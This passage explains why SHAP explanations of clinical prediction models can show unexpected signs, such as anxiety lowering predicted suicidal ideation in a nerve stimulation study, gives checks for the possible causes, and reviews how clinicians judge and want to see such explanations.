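A SHAP score may also have the opposite sign to the one a doctor expects. Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, studied people with an implanted nerve stimulator, used to treat conditions such as epilepsy. They used language models to rate 13 symptoms from clinical notes, trained boosted trees to predict the severity of one symptom from the others, and explained the trees with SHAP. More severe anxiety and self-harm went with a lower predicted severity of suicidal ideation.

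Few psychiatrists would accept this as a description of their patients. Thakkar and colleagues think it probably reflects how doctors write notes, since a doctor dealing with several symptoms at once may record some in more detail than others. For example, a note about treating a self-inflicted wound might describe the injury at length and barely mention suicidal thoughts. They say correlated symptoms and the small number of cases at some severity levels may also have contributed. The trees' average error for suicidal ideation was 1.35 severity levels, the largest for any of the five symptoms they predicted.

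Most of the other patterns matched established clinical relationships, and the researchers treat this as support for their severity ratings. The doctors in the X-ray experiment judged explanations in much the same way. If uneven notes can reverse an expected relationship, they can also create or exaggerate one, so the familiar patterns need checking too.

### Finding the cause of an unexpected sign

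The table lists five possible causes, using anxiety as the example.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Rerun the explainer, then retrain the model on resampled patients | The sign changes between runs |
| Reference point | Compare the patient with a different group, and vary anxiety in the model | The sign depends on the group, but the model's response to more anxiety stays the same |
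| Interaction | Draw an ICE curve for each patient | Predicted ideation rises with anxiety for some patients and falls for others |
| Correlated features | Switch from marginal to conditional filling, or retrain without the related symptom | Anxiety gets the expected sign |
| Flawed records | Compare the notes with questionnaires or new interviews, then retrain on corrected data | The sign survives the other checks but disappears with better data |

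Noise is the easiest cause to test for. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) compared the signs of individual patients' SHAP values across five independent runs of two kinds of model. If a sign were as random as a coin toss, all five runs would agree only one time in 16. Runs on the same patients can still share the quirks of a small sample, which is why resampling is suggested in the table. In the nerve stimulation study, each patient contributed 10 to 15 notes. Notes about the same person aren't independent, so an analyst should resample whole patients rather than individual notes.

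SHAP's reference point can mislead doctors because they usually compare a patient with normal ranges, while SHAP compares the patient with the background data. In the heart failure prototype, 95 of the 173 observations came from decompensated patients, so the average NT-proBNP was probably well above normal. A patient whose level was above normal but below that average could get a negative score, and a doctor might take this to mean that high NT-proBNP lowers the model's predicted risk.

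The display can move the reference point again. Brown and colleagues standardised each patient's scores before showing them, which involves subtracting the average of that patient's scores. If the average is +0.02, a feature's score of +0.01 becomes negative, even though the feature raised the predicted risk.

The choice of reference point can explain why one patient's score is negative, but it is a less likely reason that scores fell as severity rose in the nerve stimulation study. If the model has no interactions between features, changing the reference point shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount, so it can't reverse such a trend.

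When features are correlated, an unexpected sign can be correct but easy to misread. Suppose a model predicts ideation as three times depression minus anxiety. Both features are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Patients with one more unit of anxiety have on average 0.9 more units of depression, so their predicted ideation is higher by 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7 on average. For a patient one unit above average on both, marginal filling gives anxiety a score of −1, because among equally depressed patients the model predicts less ideation for the more anxious ones. Conditional filling gives anxiety a score of +0.8, because anxiety gets some of the credit for the depression that usually comes with it.

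Flawed records are the hardest cause to identify, because a model retrained on the same notes will learn the same error. For example, the severity scale in the nerve stimulation study uses −2 for a symptom that the note doesn't mention, −1 for one that the doctor reports as absent and 3 for a severe one. The researchers left out the −2 codes when they tracked symptoms over time. A model that treated −2 as the lowest severity would treat a missing mention as evidence of good health. An analyst could test for this by repeating the analysis on only the notes that mention both symptoms. If the sign disappears, missing mentions are the likely cause, although notes that mention both may come from unusual patients.

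Several causes can act at once, and even a sign that passes every check doesn't show that anxiety or self-harm protects anyone. Patients with severe self-harm may already be receiving intensive care, and that care may reduce their suicidal thoughts. If a hospital gave these patients less attention because their predicted ideation was low, it would be cutting back the care that made the prediction low.

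### Whether to reject a surprising explanation

Doctors who distrust surprising explanations protect patients when a model has learned something false. A psychiatrist would be right to refuse to treat self-harm as reassuring, however accurate the trees were overall. Expertise can also protect doctors from bad advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which experienced physicians resisted incorrect AI advice better than laypeople did.

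Doctors who accept only explanations that match what they know may reject true ones and learn nothing new from the model. Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 16 studies and found that clinicians were more likely to accept predictions and explanations that agreed with their knowledge. In *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023), a study of 112 developers and clinicians working on a shared system, one clinician wondered whether a system that kept pointing to an unfamiliar biomarker was producing "utter nonsense" or had found something that doctors didn't know. The developers hoped that explanations would reveal new knowledge, while the clinicians used them to confirm what they already knew.

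Suppose developers offer a hospital 100 models, half of them sound, each with a faithful explanation. Doctors find the explanations familiar for 45 of the sound models and 30 of the faulty ones, because a faulty model can still use many sensible features. Of the 75 models with familiar explanations, 60% are sound, compared with 20% of the 25 with surprising ones. A surprising explanation is a good reason to investigate, but rejecting all 25 of those models would discard five sound ones, and accepting the other 75 would let in 30 faulty ones. If the explanations had nothing to do with the models, familiarity would not help doctors identify the sound ones, because 50% of the models in each group would be sound.

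Doctors don't always dismiss surprises. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) watched 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians use a system that shows a patient's risk over time and the main factors behind it. Clinicians who disagreed with the system didn't necessarily trust it less, and they often reconsidered when it showed plausible evidence. Senior clinicians examined the underlying data more actively than junior ones. Overall, the clinicians were more confident with the system than without it but about equally accurate, so their confidence doesn't prove that these checks worked.

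### What clinicians ask for when explanations vary

Clinicians don't expect every patient to get the same explanation. *What Clinicians Want* (2019) defines consistent explanations as those that change visibly when the prediction changes and vary only with clinically relevant differences, whatever the design of the underlying model. By this definition, a feature's attribution can have different signs for two patients because their kidneys work differently, but its sign shouldn't change because developers retrained the model.

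Clinicians need more than a score to judge which kind of difference they are seeing. Those interviewed by Haas and colleagues asked for normal ranges, how each value had changed over time, and how much it had changed from the patient's starting level. In the studies reviewed by Van Dort and colleagues, clinicians wanted the patient's other results beside the explanation, related features grouped, and arrows or words showing whether a value was rising or falling. They also wanted to know which factors they could change through treatment.

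A chart could meet several of these requests by showing the patient's value, the normal range and the comparison group's average on the same line. A doctor could then see that a raised NT-proBNP has a negative score only because most of the comparison group is sicker. The chart would still need a short label. Negative percentages confused some clinicians in the reviewed studies, and clinicians had trouble with SHAP plots or values in four of the five studies that discussed SHAP. The German interviewers had explained how to read their chart, which is probably one reason it was better received.

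Brown and colleagues surveyed 39 clinicians, and 30 preferred to see only the few most important features. A short list makes patients harder to compare, because when a feature is missing from one patient's list, the doctor can't tell how its effect differs for that patient. Clinicians in several of the reviewed studies suggested showing a brief summary with details available on request, which would let a doctor look up the missing feature.

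The clinicians in the study by Zhu and colleagues wanted counterintuitive findings to come with links to clinical guidelines. Such links would help when a relationship is well established but unfamiliar to the doctor. No guideline will cover a relationship that is new to medicine, so the system would then do better to show how many similar patients the prediction is based on and what happened to them.
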